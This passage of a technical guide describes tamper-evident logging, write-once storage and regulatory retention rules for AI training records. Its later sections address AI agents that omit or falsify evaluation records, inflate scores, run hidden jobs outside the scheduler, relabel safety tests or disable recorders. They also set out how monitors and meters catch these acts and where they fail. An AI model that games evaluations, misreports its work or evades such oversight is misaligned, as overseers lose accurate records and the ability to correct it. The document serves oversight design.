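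If the company has said it will publish a head every hour and none arrives, the witnesses know that something is wrong. A company that publishes whenever it likes can pause while it rewrites recent records without alerting them. The draft also recommends that the company add each record when it produces it, because nobody could tell whether it had left records out of a batch assembled at the end of the month. If the company tells anyone that the log is witnessed, it must also tell them who the witnesses are. It may not claim any outside assurance for records added since the last witnessed head.

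According to Mih, the window for backdating an entry is the declared interval plus the witness's delay. In record 7, the evaluation finished at 16:42. If the next head goes out at 17:00, an employee has 18 minutes to replace 0.71 with 0.91 before the head reaches any witness. The evaluation job could request cosignatures immediately, which adds less than a second for Valsorda's keyserver. But witnesses can infer from an unscheduled head that something has just happened. An hourly schedule seems a reasonable compromise for most records, with an immediate head for evaluations that a release depends on.

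A log service that only registers heads cannot fully replace a witness. Under SCITT, the IETF's design for logging signed statements, a service can accept a head as an ordinary statement and confirm that it existed at a certain time, then do the same for a conflicting head an hour later. Mih therefore requires a witness to compare each head's stated predecessor with the last head the witness accepted.

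The draft also advises witnesses to keep all the heads they receive, while the public protocol requires only the latest. The extra copies help in a dispute. If a customer presents a conflicting head of size 8, a witness that kept its own head of that size can compare the two. A witness with only a later head would need a consistency proof from the company, which might claim to have lost the data.

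Mih claims "completeness" for such a log, meaning that nobody has removed an entry from the committed sequence. This is narrower than what people mean when they ask whether any record is missing. The draft states that the log does not show whether the producer submitted every record or keeps a second log elsewhere.

The draft uses a variant of the Merkle tree called a Merkle Mountain Range, which keeps the tops of several complete trees instead of one root. A log of seven entries would have three tops, covering four, two and one entries. Existing public witnesses check proofs for ordinary Merkle trees, so the company would do better to adopt the draft's rules and keep its current tree.

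### When witnesses are offline

With a threshold of 4 of 5, the company can carry on if one witness is down. If two are down, no new head gets enough cosignatures. Training can continue and the pipeline can keep adding records, but the release job should wait. The company should also log the outage, because until the witnesses return, new records are no better protected than those in an unwitnessed log.

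Lowering the threshold to get through an outage would be a mistake. If a company that normally needs 5 of 7 cosignatures accepted 3 of 7 for a weekend, it could show two versions of the log even if every witness were honest. The threshold should therefore be set in the readers' software, where the company cannot change it alone.

Under the public protocol, a returning witness needs only one consistency proof from the last size it approved, however many heads it missed. The checkpointed local log is stricter because each head refers to the previous head, and a witness must treat a mismatch as evidence of tampering, "never as an error to be retried". A witness that missed the 14:00 head would have to reject the 15:00 head, so the company must deliver the missed heads in order.

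Restoring the log from a backup causes more trouble than an outage. Suppose the log server fails after the witnesses have cosigned a head covering 11 entries, and the company restores the previous night's backup, which has only eight. The company must recover entries 9 to 11 exactly and in the same order, because no honest witness will cosign a log in which they differ. The witnesses cannot supply the entries, since they have only the root hash. If the company cannot find them elsewhere, it has to close the log and start another under a new name.

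## Keeping the records on write-once storage

Witnesses can stop the company from rewriting its log unnoticed, but they cannot recover data the company has deleted. If the employee deletes record 7 and its salt from the company's file server, every tree head still verifies, but the score is lost.

Write-once storage accepts new data but blocks changes and deletions until a set date. The usual abbreviation is WORM, for "write once, read many".

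### How Amazon S3 Object Lock works

Amazon S3 is a storage service from Amazon Web Services (AWS) that keeps files, which it calls objects, in buckets. Its write-once feature, Object Lock, works only in buckets that keep every version of a file. If someone uploads another file under record 7's name, S3 adds a second version and leaves the first in place.

AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* describes two kinds of lock, and an object version can have both. A retention period protects the version until a given date. The minimum is one day, and AWS sets no maximum. Users with the right permission can extend the period. A legal hold has no end date, which suits an audit of unknown length. But any user with permission to place legal holds can also remove them, so a hold alone is little protection against an administrator.

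Each retention period has one of two modes. In governance mode, users with a special permission can shorten the period or delete the version early. Amazon's web console sends the override automatically, so a user with that permission can delete a locked file there as if it were not locked. In compliance mode, no user can delete the version or shorten its period, not even the root user, who otherwise has full control of the account. An AI agent that cleans up failed runs with an administrator's permissions might therefore delete evaluations locked in governance mode, but could not delete those locked in compliance mode.

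S3 rejects a request to delete a particular locked version. If the request gives only the file name, S3 reports success but just adds a delete marker, so the record looks deleted while the locked version remains. Asking for the file by name returns the newest version, which may be the employee's 0.91, so an auditor should ask for every version of record 7 and check each one against the commitment in the log.

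### What the owner still controls

Object Lock does not ensure that the company stores accurate or complete records. If the evaluation job uploads a false score of 0.91, S3 will protect that score for ten years. The company can also keep a result out of the record by never uploading it.

The company also chooses the retention period. A bucket can have a default, such as ten years, but a setting on an individual upload overrides it. If a job uploads record 7 with a retention period of one day, the record can be deleted the next day. The company can prevent this with a bucket policy that sets a minimum period, although whoever controls the policy can relax it for later uploads. Once a record's period ends, the company can delete the record without telling anyone, so it should tell its auditors the end date in advance.

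According to AWS, the only way to remove a version in compliance mode early is to delete the account. If the company keeps its records in a separate account, fewer engineers can interfere with them, but the company can also close that account without disrupting anything else. A second copy in the auditor's account would survive the closure.

### Why the log and the storage need each other

Without a log, a locked bucket is weak evidence for outsiders. The company could keep two buckets, one with a score of 0.71 and one with 0.91, and show each to a different reader. Both files would be locked and unaltered, but with a witnessed log, only one of them would match the entry for record 7. An auditor can also use the log to check which records should be in storage, and so notice if one has disappeared after its retention period.

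The pipeline should store each record before logging its commitment. If it crashes between the two steps, the company has a stored record with no log entry and can submit the record again. In the opposite order, a crash could leave a permanent log entry for a record that was never stored.

The log's own data also belongs in locked storage. If the log server writes every entry to a locked bucket before it signs a head, the company can recover from a server failure with the exact entries that match its witnesses' records. Full tiles suit this storage because they never change.

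### The rule for American broker-dealers

In the United States, Rule 17a-4(f) of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) governs how broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for clients or for themselves, keep electronic records. According to the SEC, these firms formerly had to keep such records only in a write-once format, which nobody could rewrite or erase.

The SEC relaxed this requirement on 12 October 2022, as the law firm Sidley (2022) reported. Firms may still use write-once storage, or they may keep an audit trail from which they can recreate an original record after somebody has altered, overwritten or erased it. The SEC wanted to give firms more flexibility and bring the rule closer to current practice. According to another law firm's summary, Goodwin's *SEC Revamps Broker-Dealer Recordkeeping Requirements; "Audit Trail" Alternative Replaces "WORM" Format* (2022), the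 trail must also preserve the versions in between. If someone changed a score from 0.71 to 0.80 and then to 0.91, the firm would have to be able to reproduce both earlier scores.

A tamper-evident log of commitments would fail this test because it can reveal the change but cannot reproduce 0.71. An experiment tracker with a full edit history might pass, as long as no administrator tampers with the history. Logging a commitment to each edit would let an auditor detect tampering. Model developers could therefore reasonably keep every version in an ordinary database and log a commitment to each one, although compliance mode protects better against deletion.

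AWS reports that Cohasset Associates, a consulting firm, has assessed Object Lock for use under Rule 17a-4(f) and two similar financial rules. The assessment concerns brokers' records and is not an SEC approval. For a model developer, it mainly suggests that a demanding industry has scrutinized the feature.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets record-keeping duties for high-risk systems. These include systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and certain systems in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I. If a manufacturer built the medicines model into a regulated medical device, the model would probably belong to the second group.

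Under the EU AI Act's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically over its lifetime. "Lifetime" might suggest that training counts, but the purposes in the article all concern a system in use. The logs should help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its sale, and supervise its operation. For remote biometric identification, the article also prescribes a minimum content:

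- the start and end of each use
- the reference database
- the input that led to a match
- the people who verified the result

A later retraining might count as a substantial modification, but the original training falls outside these purposes. A system that logs its use in a pharmacy could comply with Article 12 without keeping any of the eight records. The article also does not require the logs to be tamper-evident.

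Training records matter more for the technical documentation, which the provider must use to demonstrate compliance. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and sells it under its own name. The requirements include quality criteria for training, validation and test data, so records 1 and 7 would be natural evidence.

| Material | Who keeps it | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
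| Automatic logs of the system in use | The provider, if it controls them | 6 months |
| Automatic logs of the system in use | The deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system | 6 months |
| Technical documentation, quality management documents, declaration of conformity | The provider | 10 years after the system goes on the market |

Article 19 of the EU AI Act sets the first retention period, but data protection law can set a different one. The appliedAI Institute describes the deployer's duty, and Mishcon de Reya's *Article 18 Documentation Keeping* reproduces the ten-year rule.

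In July 2026, the European Union amended the Act to postpone these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to the products in Annex I. A system already on the market by then is covered only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Small and medium-sized companies may use a simplified form for the technical documentation. The European Commission can limit some duties, including those on logs and retention, for products already covered by safety laws that give equivalent protection.

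### A retention plan for the medicines model

Even if the medicines model never counts as high-risk, ten years is a sensible period for keeping the eight records, because they might take up only 80 kilobytes with their signatures and proofs. The retention period for the model files needs more thought.

The estimate below uses an assumed storage price of 2 cents per gigabyte per month and excludes upload and download fees. It is for a model whose weights take up 30 gigabytes, about as much as Llama-3.1-8B, and a pipeline that saves a checkpoint every 2,000 steps. Each of the nine checkpoints before the final one takes up 120 gigabytes, including the optimizer state, which is the extra data needed to resume training.

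| Data | Size | Lock | Cost for the whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| The eight records, with signatures and proofs | 80 kilobytes | 10 years, compliance mode | Under 1 cent |
| Training data, code, test questions and measurements from each step | 2 gigabytes | 10 years, compliance mode, encrypted | $4.80 |
| The existing model from which training started | 30 gigabytes | 10 years, compliance mode | $72 |
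| The released weights | 30 gigabytes | 10 years, compliance mode | $72 |
| Nine earlier checkpoints | 1,080 gigabytes | 6 months, governance mode | $129.60 |

The total is about $278. Also keeping the nine earlier checkpoints for ten years would raise it to about $2,740. The earlier checkpoints are useful to anyone who wants to repeat part of the training, so the company should extend their retention if a dispute begins within the six months. The starting model is worth storing even if it is free to download today, since its publisher may withdraw it.

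The AI Act's ten-year retention period runs from the day the system goes on the market, so keeping a record for ten years from upload is slightly too short. If the pipeline stored record 7 on 9 March 2026 and sales began on 1 June, a fixed period would end 12 weeks early. With S3's variable retention, the company can instead place an event hold on the record at upload and release it on the day sales begin. S3 then sets the end date to ten years after the release.

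Mistakes in setting the retention period can be expensive in compliance mode. If someone typed 100 years instead of ten for a copy of Llama-3.1-405B, which takes up 2,276 gigabytes, the company would have to pay about $55,000 over the century or close the account. AWS suggests testing retention settings in governance mode first, and a bucket policy can also limit the retention period.

### Erasing personal data

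The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, to have their personal data erased. Record 8 names the person who approved the release, and the training data may include questions from patients. If the company locks this material in readable form for ten years, it cannot comply with a valid erasure request.

The log itself contains only salted commitments. For the locked files, the company can encrypt each patient's examples with a separate key before uploading them. When a patient asks for erasure, the company:

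1. destroys the key, which makes the locked copy unreadable
2. deletes any unencrypted copies
3. destroys the salts for that patient's examples
4. logs that an erasure took place, without naming the patient

The other examples remain verifiable if the dataset's manifest lists a separate commitment for each one. A salt and a key take up 32 bytes each, so storing them for a million patients with one example each would take 64 megabytes. The company must keep these salts and keys out of write-once storage, because a locked backup would undo the erasure.

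An employee who can destroy salts could use that power to hide evidence, for example by destroying the salt of record 7 and calling it a privacy request. Record 7 contains no personal data, so the company can lock its salt in compliance mode along with the record. For record 8, the company can put the name in a separate file with its own salt, so that erasing the name leaves the date of the decision and the link to the evaluation intact.

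### Whether the remaining hash is personal data

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, addressed this question for blockchains in *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026). The guidelines treat encrypted personal data as personal data, and do the same for a salted hash of personal data, even when the original is stored elsewhere. The board expects that once the salt is deleted, nobody should be able to link the hash to the original, provided that the hash function remains secure and the salt never leaked. It accepts anonymizing data as a response to an erasure request, but warns that this is difficult in practice.

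The hash in the company's log is therefore personal data while the salt exists, and probably stops being personal data when every copy of the salt and the original is gone, including copies outside the company. If the company once opened record 8 for a customer, that customer can still match the name to the log entry, so the company has to ask the customer to delete those copies too.

Destroying a key is less final than destroying a salt, because the encrypted file still contains all the data. The EDPB warns that even the best encryption will eventually fail if a blockchain keeps the data indefinitely. The company can limit this risk by deleting the encrypted files when their retention period ends. A 32-byte hash is too short to contain a patient's whole question, so breaking the hash function would at most help someone confirm a guess.

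The EDPB is most confident about "perfectly hiding" commitments, which reveal nothing even to someone with unlimited computing power. The company's H(r ‖ m) falls short of this, because such a person could try every salt and rule out some guesses about the record. A Pedersen commitment does meet the standard:

c = g^m · h^r

Here *m* is the record's hash read as a number, *r* is the secret random value, and *g* and *h* are public elements of a mathematical group. For every possible *m*, some *r* gives the same *c*. The drawback is that anyone who finds the number *x* for which h = g^x can open the commitment to a different record *m′*, using

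r′ = r + (m − m′)/x

A large quantum computer could find *x*, so the salted hash is safer for the score in record 7, which the company must not be able to change. A Pedersen commitment might suit the name in record 8.

The EDPB's guidelines are not entirely consistent about hashes. In one passage the EDPB accepts keyed hashes and commitments where something has to be stored on a blockchain, but it later advises against storing hashed personal data there because correcting and erasing it is so difficult. The EDPB also exempts blockchains that a single organisation runs for itself from part of the guidance, and the company's log is not a blockchain. But the GDPR applies to both, and the EDPB does not accept technical impossibility as an excuse for breaking it. The company should therefore decide how it will erase names before it starts logging them.

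## Recording a pipeline that runs itself

So far, people at the medicines company have started the jobs, and the pipeline has recorded them. Suppose the company hands the work to AI agents. One prepares the data, another launches the training run, and a third writes the evaluation script, runs it and files record 7. The Merkle tree, the witnesses and the locked storage work as before. But an agent can now omit a record or file a wrong one, by mistake or because its task rewards a good score. Perhaps no person saw the work itself.

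Some laboratories have already automated part of their pipelines. METR, an outside assessor, spent 11 weeks studying how Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses AI in its own research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR reported in November 2026 that human researchers remain in control, but it saw signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon play a larger role.

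### More records than people can read

In September 2026, Anthropic published figures on how it oversees its agents. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. Anthropic analysed more than a billion of their decisions from August. At one minute per decision, reading them all would have taken about 99,000 people working full time that month.

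Software therefore does almost all of the reading. One monitor checks every action before it takes effect, and it blocked about one decision in 47,000. Another reads the agents' transcripts afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week for further automated review. About 50 of those reach a person. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that one or two transcripts per 1,000 are flagged. If both figures cover the same transcripts, there are 50 to 100 million a week, and people read at most one in a million.

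Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) estimate in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. The July intrusion at Hugging Face alone involved roughly 17,600 actions, and Help Net Security's *Halo-record* calculates that an investigator reading one a minute would need twelve days without a break.

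People can still read a random sample, which works for common faults. If 1% of records are false and reviewers recognise every false one they see, a sample of *n* records contains at least one with probability 1 − 0.99^n. This probability passes 95% at 299 records. But if only one of 10,000 records is a falsified evaluation, a sample of the same size has a 3% chance of including it. The company therefore needs checks that software can run on every record, and it has to design the pipeline to allow them.

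### A recorder the agents cannot change

The recorder is the component that submits records to the log, and where it runs matters more than its features. Halo-record, a small open-source program by Brian Kuan, runs inside an agent and writes each of the agent's actions to a hash chain. Adding it takes one line of Python, which an agent with permission to edit its own code could presumably remove. Help Net Security suggests adding an outside witness that stores the number of records. The witness would reveal if a record it had already counted was deleted, but not if an action was never recorded.

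The company should run the recorder as a separate service, on a machine and under an account that no agent can use. Agents must not be able to read its signing key, change its code or settings, stop it, or start a job under its identity. The last restriction matters because, with Sigstore's short-lived keys, an agent that can start a job as the recorder can sign anything. Agents also should not control the system that grants these permissions.

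Agents may also be able to switch off the recorder without logging in to its machine, for example if they write the configuration files that the company's deployment software applies every night. Changes to the recorder should need approval from a person outside the team whose runs it records. If the recorder stops, the scheduler (the program that assigns jobs to machines) should stop launching jobs. Otherwise the agents' work goes unrecorded whenever the recorder crashes.

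### Records from the scheduler, storage and network

An agent's transcript is a poor source for these records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, always on a small scale. The recorder should instead collect facts from the systems that an agent has to use to get anything done:

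| Fact | Source | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Which job ran, where and for how long | Scheduler | What the code did |
| Which files the job read and wrote, with their hashes | Storage system | Whether the data was suitable |
| Which outside addresses the job contacted | Network gateway | What any encrypted traffic contained |
| The score | The evaluation's output file | Whether the script measures safety |

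If the agent reports a score of 0.91 but the output file contains 0.71, the recorder enters 0.71 in record 7. It can also log the agent's report as a separate record, with the agent as its author, because the discrepancy is useful to an investigator.

This does not help if the agent wrote a script that puts 0.91 in the output file regardless of the answers. The company can keep approved evaluation scripts in a folder that agents cannot write to, and accept a record 7 only from a job that ran one of them. The agent can still choose when to run the test, but it cannot change the script.

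### Start records and job numbers

So that an agent cannot quietly abandon an evaluation that is going badly, the scheduler should submit a start record through the recorder and wait for the log to accept it before it assigns any processors to the job. The start record contains:

- the job's number and the agent that requested it
- the hashes of the code, the data and the model checkpoint
- the number of GPUs
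- the purpose, such as "safety test for release"
- a deadline for the end record

When the job ends, the recorder logs an end record that includes the hash of the start record. A start record that still has no end record after the deadline needs an explanation. Because the job's purpose is already in the log, nobody can relabel a safety test as a trial run after seeing a poor result.

The scheduler gives each job the next number as soon as it receives the request, even if the job later fails or an agent cancels it. The log's own entry numbers can't reveal missing jobs, because the log numbers only the entries it receives. Suppose the agent ran the safety test six times, as jobs 412 to 417, and only job 415, which had the best score, reached the log. An auditor who already has job 411 would notice that 412, 413 and 414 are missing. The auditor would not notice that 416 and 417 are missing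 until job 418 reached the log, so the scheduler should also log the highest job number it has assigned every hour.

The counter has to keep its value across restarts, or two different jobs could both be number 412. A company with several schedulers needs a separate series of numbers for each, and a logged list of the schedulers so that nobody can add an unlisted one. Even then, if someone bypasses the schedulers and starts a job directly on a machine, the job gets no number and leaves no gap in any series.

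### Reconciling the log with the meters

A job that bypasses the scheduler still occupies processors. The company can look for such jobs by comparing the log with a meter that the agents cannot change, much as an accountant compares a firm's books with its bank statement. A convenient unit is the GPU-hour, one GPU in use for one hour. The unexplained remainder is

U = M − (J + K)

where M is the metered total, J is the sum of GPUs × hours over all logged jobs, and K is logged time outside jobs, such as starting machines and maintaining them.

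Suppose the company rents 64 GPUs from a cloud provider. In a week of 168 hours, it could use at most 10,752 GPU-hours. The provider's meter and the log give these invented figures:

| Item | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Provider's meter (M) | 10,000 |
| Logged training runs | 7,900 |
| Logged evaluations | 420 |
| Logged data preparation | 310 |
| Logged start-up and maintenance (K) | 650 |
| Remainder (U) | 720 |
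| Tolerance, 2% of M | 200 |

Small differences are normal because clocks differ slightly and the provider may round each session up to a full minute. The company can set the tolerance using data from weeks when somebody accounted for every machine by hand. Here the remainder exceeds the tolerance by 520 GPU-hours, so somebody has to investigate.

Readings for individual machines show that one machine with eight GPUs was in use for 75 hours without a logged job, which accounts for 600 of the missing GPU-hours. An agent had logged in to it directly and started a training run. The company adds a record of this run with the date it found the run, leaving 120 GPU-hours unexplained. That is within the tolerance, but the company should log those hours as unexplained rather than add them to maintenance.

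Someone who knows a fixed tolerance can hide usage within it. Hiding 200 GPU-hours every week adds up to 10,400 in a year, more than the company's whole use in the example week. A running total of the weekly discrepancies would reveal this. If ordinary errors average zero, are independent and have a standard deviation of 80 GPU-hours a week, their sum over 52 weeks has a standard deviation of 80 × √52, or about 580. The hidden hours would stand out long before the end of the year.

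Small hidden jobs are hard to detect from GPU-hours, so the company has to rely on the job numbers to find them. If one safety test uses eight GPUs for 15 minutes, five hidden tests use 10 GPU-hours, or 0.1% of the week's total. An agent might also run the test inside a job whose start record describes it as data preparation. Neither the GPU-hours nor the job numbers would reveal this, but the storage system would show that a job recorded as data preparation had read the model checkpoint and the test questions.

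Storage use can provide a second check on training runs. Each checkpoint of the medicines model takes up 120 gigabytes, including the optimizer state, so a hidden run that saves nine checkpoints writes more than a terabyte of data that doesn't match any logged job.

### A gate before release

These checks produce warnings, which a team in a hurry can ignore. With a release gate, the program that puts models into service hashes the weights and loads them only if the log contains their complete lineage, much as browsers reject unlogged certificates. The model from the agent's hidden run of 600 GPU-hours then can't be deployed.

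For the medicines model, the gate would require that:

- all eight records are in the log, with valid proofs and enough cosignatures
- every job in the lineage has a start record and an end record
- the release decision lists every evaluation that read this checkpoint, according to the storage system
- the company has explained any remainder above the tolerance for the weeks of training

The third requirement deals with the five bad evaluations. They did not go into making the model, so its lineage can be complete even if they are missing. Without this requirement, an agent that omitted them would pass the gate with its best score.

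The gate works only if all weights bound for customers pass through it and no agent can change its rules. It also doesn't cover models that stay on the research machines. A laboratory could apply a lighter check there, such as refusing to load any weights without a start record for the run that produced them. This would slow some experiments, but the delay is probably worthwhile because agents can do a lot of work with an unreleased model.

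Honest teams will sometimes fail the check too, because crashes can destroy records. The company can repeat an evaluation under a new job number. Repeating a training run is expensive, but re-running segments of it may supply some of the missing evidence. For urgent cases, two people could jointly override the gate, with their names and reasons recorded in the log. If half of all releases need an override, the company should repair the recorder rather than treat overrides as routine.

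### Atlas: attested pipeline steps

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) combines several of these measures in a prototype. The prototype uses trusted execution environments, which are areas of a processor's memory that the rest of the machine cannot read or change, even with administrator rights. The processor can also sign a statement of which software it loaded there, which others can check remotely. The prototype uses Intel's version, TDX, and its three designers work at Intel.

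The recorder in Atlas is a small program in its own container beside the pipeline. It follows the work through Kubeflow, which schedules machine learning jobs, so its records come from the scheduler's events and the training code needs little change. A step proceeds as follows:

1. The recorder hashes each input and asks a verification service to check it. The service checks the signatures, the expected hashes, the evidence that earlier steps ran as planned, and the chain of records behind the input.
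2. The step runs inside the trusted environment, while the recorder tracks changes to the data, weights and settings.
3. The recorder writes an attestation containing the hashes of all inputs and outputs, the measurements of the hardware and software, and the hashes of the inputs' own attestations. It signs this with a key that the trusted environment generated.
4. A modified version of Rekor checks the signature and the measurements before it adds the attestation to the log.

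The first step is a small check before every job. If an agent used unrecorded data for training, the company could discover this before paying for the evaluation.

For record 5, the attestation would tie the training run to one program. If the hardware works as intended, an agent with root access to the machine could not change that program in memory or sign with its key. But an agent that is allowed to submit its own code can simply run a faulty script inside the trusted environment and receive a valid attestation for it, so Atlas still needs the approved scripts.

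The Atlas prototype handled two fine-tuning pipelines. One adapted BERT, an older language model, and the other trained a BGE reranker, which sorts search results by relevance, on Intel processors. Each of the reranker's training examples combined a query with a matching text and a non-matching one. Atlas tracked versions of the reranker built on two small language models, Gemma-2B and MiniCPM-2B. Training overhead stayed below 8% in every test and came mostly from writing the records. Verification time grew in proportion to model size, and caching and parallel checks cut it by up to half.

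Spoczynski and colleagues call these measurements preliminary, and they based their security analysis on the design without attacking the prototype. Two shortcuts would need fixing before a company relied on the prototype. The recorder keeps new records in a local cache before sending them to the log, so they are unprotected for a while. The recorder also contains the verification service, so anyone who takes over this program controls both the records and the checks.

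The larger gap concerns GPUs, which do most of the computation in training a big model. Atlas protects data moving between the main processor and the GPU, but support for attesting the GPU's own computation was still limited, and Atlas leaves runs spread over many machines for future work. It also relies on the log's operator being honest, though outside witnesses could reduce that reliance.

### PunkGo: a record of each agent action

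Zhang's system, PunkGo, works at a finer scale than Atlas, recording single actions such as changing a file or running a command. An agent submits each action to the core program, which checks that the agent may touch the target, deducts units from the agent's budget, adds the action to a Merkle tree under the next number, and returns a receipt. Reading uses no units, creating something uses 10, changing something uses 15, and running a command uses at least 25. In one test, an agent with 100 units made six changes, and the core refused the seventh because only 10 units were left.

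For risky actions, the owner can require human approval. The core logs each request before anyone answers it, so the log contains it even if the person refuses or never responds. A refusal still costs the agent 20% of the price, which discourages it from testing the limits with repeated requests. The medicines company could use this rule for deleting evaluations and releasing models.

Recording an action in PunkGo took about 1.3 milliseconds or less at the median, and its core handled roughly 400 actions a second on a desktop computer. Anthropic's billion decisions in August average about 370 a second, so a single copy would have had almost no spare capacity for busy periods. PunkGo's proofs would become a problem much sooner, because the software reads every stored hash whenever it adds an entry. Zhang found a test with 100,000 entries impractical. This is a fault of the implementation,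 since other log software handles far larger trees. PunkGo is meant for one person's computer.

A more basic limit is that the core does not run commands itself. The agent runs each command and then reports the hashes of its input and output. The core checks the format of these hashes, but not whether the files exist. If an agent runs a command without reporting it, it leaves no record unless something else confines the agent. PunkGo leaves that confinement to whoever deploys it.

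Zhang suggests comparing the agents' reports with the operating system's trace of system calls, the requests through which programs open files or start other programs. This would apply the rule about lower layers to individual actions. Matching the two records is difficult because one reported action may correspond to thousands of system calls, and Zhang regards it as a separate research problem.

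Forbidden actions leave no record either. In a test with 20 submissions, the core logged the 15 permitted actions and rejected the other five without a log entry. If an agent had tried five times to overwrite the evaluation records, an investigator would want to know. Zhang argues that charging for each attempt limits such probing, but the core rejects a forbidden action before charging for it, so this seems to work only for actions that need approval. The core can be extended to log rejections, and a training pipeline should use that extension.

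### If the hardware, the recorder or the meters are unsound

Researchers have broken trusted hardware before, but Atlas excludes physical attacks and side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signals such as timing. This matters most if the company itself is under suspicion, because the machines may be in its own building. An agent cannot physically open a server, but it might still attack the hardware through software.

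A witnessed log limits the harm from such a break. Someone who extracts a signing key in 2028 can forge new attestations, but cannot insert one among the entries that witnesses cosigned in 2026. The log doesn't protect against a forger who already had the key in 2026. If that forger's record concealed a large run, the meters would still reveal it, because their readings don't depend on the key.

Agents may also write the recorder's code. Mint reports that AI collaborates on or leads more than 90% of Anthropic's AI research and development work, so logging software is unlikely to remain an exception. The best answer is to keep the recorder small enough for people to read. Atlas's library for writing records has about 2,300 lines of code, and halo-record has about 5,300. A reviewer could read either within days and then check only the changes. The company can then log the hash of the approved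 version and use trusted hardware to show that this version is running.

Reading the recorder's code will not reveal every fault, especially in the outside libraries it depends on. People should also test the recorder by submitting ordinary-looking jobs with known contents and comparing the records with what they submitted. They can switch it off to see whether the scheduler stops. A second recorder, written by another team, would make a hidden fault less likely to go unnoticed.

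Meters often belong to the company whose log they are supposed to check. This matters little when the meters are used to catch deception by agents, provided that no agent can change the readings, but it matters a great deal when they are used to catch deception by the company. A company that rents its processors can let an auditor get the bill directly from the cloud provider, so it could not falsify the bill without the provider's help. A company that owns its data centre has no such bill, and the auditor may have only the electricity supplier's readings.

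Outside evaluators could inspect the meters on site. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announces plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, who would have access comparable to that of Anthropic's internal risk assessment teams and would monitor figures such as those on agent oversight. If they see only the company's dashboards, they still depend on its meters, so they should also be able to take readings from individual machines. At an assumed 0.7 kilowatts per GPU, the hidden run of 600 GPU-hours would have used about 420 kilowatt-hours, which is easy to see on a single machine's meter but too small to notice in a large data centre's electricity bill.

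## Checking a model's lineage against the log

An auditor who checks the medicines model should start from the files that customers run and work back to the training data. If the auditor started from the training data instead, the company could present a well-documented training run that produced a different model.

The auditor needs four things before the visit:

- the log's name and public key
- the witnesses' public keys and the minimum number of cosignatures
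- a tree head saved on an earlier visit
- a list of who may sign each kind of record

If the company writes the list of signers after the audit begins, it can add whichever identity signed record 7. It should therefore log the list before training starts, and log every later change to it.

The company then gives the auditor the records with their salts, signatures, entry numbers and inclusion proofs. The auditor can't find the records without the company's help, because the log contains only salted commitments and a search for the model's hash would find nothing.

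### From the released files back to the data

Suppose the auditor saved a head of size 8 on the day of the release, and the log now has 2,000 entries. The audit runs as follows:

1. Download the model from the place where customers get it, and compute its root hash using the chunk size in the manifest.
2. Ask for every release record that names this root hash. Here there is only record 8.
3. Check the signature on record 8, and check that the signer is the release job. Sigstore's verification command asks for the expected identity and for the provider that vouched for it, because a different provider might vouch for the same name on someone else's behalf.
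4. Compute the commitment from record 8 and its salt, and use the inclusion proof to connect it to a recent head with enough cosignatures.
5. Check that the recent head is consistent with the saved head of size 8, then save the recent one for the next visit.
6. Follow the hash in record 8 to record 7, and repeat steps 3 and 4 with the signer expected for that record. Continue to record 6, record 5 and records 1 to 4.
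7. Fetch whatever each hash refers to, such as the test questions, evaluation script, model checkpoint, settings, code and data, and hash it again.
8. List every link that did not resolve.

Step 1 can fail for a harmless reason. Companies often compress a model before release by storing each weight in fewer bits, which changes every hash. The lineage then needs another record for the conversion, and the auditor should ask whether the evaluation tested the compressed model or the original.

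The auditor also has to read the records, because every cryptographic check can pass for a model whose score is below the company's minimum.

Working backwards finds only the records that the release depends on. If the company logged five other evaluations of the same checkpoint, record 8 may not link to them. The auditor should therefore also search forwards from record 6 for every evaluation of that checkpoint, then compare the records it finds with the scheduler's job numbers and the storage system's list of reads. Metered GPU-hours can reveal larger jobs that are missing from both.

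An invented audit might produce this list:

| Link | Finding |
|---|---|
| Released files to record 8 | Hashes match |
| Record 8 to record 7 | Resolved, but the score is below the company's minimum |
| Record 7 to the test and the script | Hashes match |
| Record 7 to records 6 and 5 | Resolved |
| Record 5 to the settings | Resolved |
| Record 5 to the code | Resolved, but the code downloads the latest version of one library |
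| Record 5 to the existing model | The publisher has withdrawn it; the company's locked copy matches |
| Record 5 to the training data | 39,988 of 40,000 examples match; 12 have no salt |

The 12 examples may belong to patients who asked for erasure, in which case the log should contain matching erasure records. The library version is harder to resolve because nobody recorded which one the training run used. A report that said only "lineage verified" would omit both gaps.

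### AuditWeave and software for following links

An auditor can follow eight records by hand, but an automated pipeline may produce thousands. *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) presents a small Python library that takes a conclusion and returns the evidence behind it. The library is meant for reviewers in fields such as auditing and finance, where a person relies on a conclusion that an AI system proposed.

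AuditWeave sorts events into six types: source, retrieval (selecting material to answer a query), transformation, inference (a model's output), decision, and attestation (a person's approval of an earlier event). Each event records who was responsible for it and links to the events it depends on. For the medicines model, the training data could be a source, the training run a transformation, and the release approval an attestation. A tool called the navigator would follow the links back from the approval and list the events in reading order, one per line, with a stamp showing whether the record still verifies.

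The events form a hash chain in a single file, and an event can include a document's hash instead of its contents.

Nakrani measured the library's speed on one processor core. Recording an event took about 22 microseconds, versus 0.24 microseconds for adding it to an ordinary list without hashes. This is 93 times as long but negligible compared with a training job. Verifying 100,000 events took 1.21 seconds, and tracing a conclusion that depended on all of them took 0.11 seconds.

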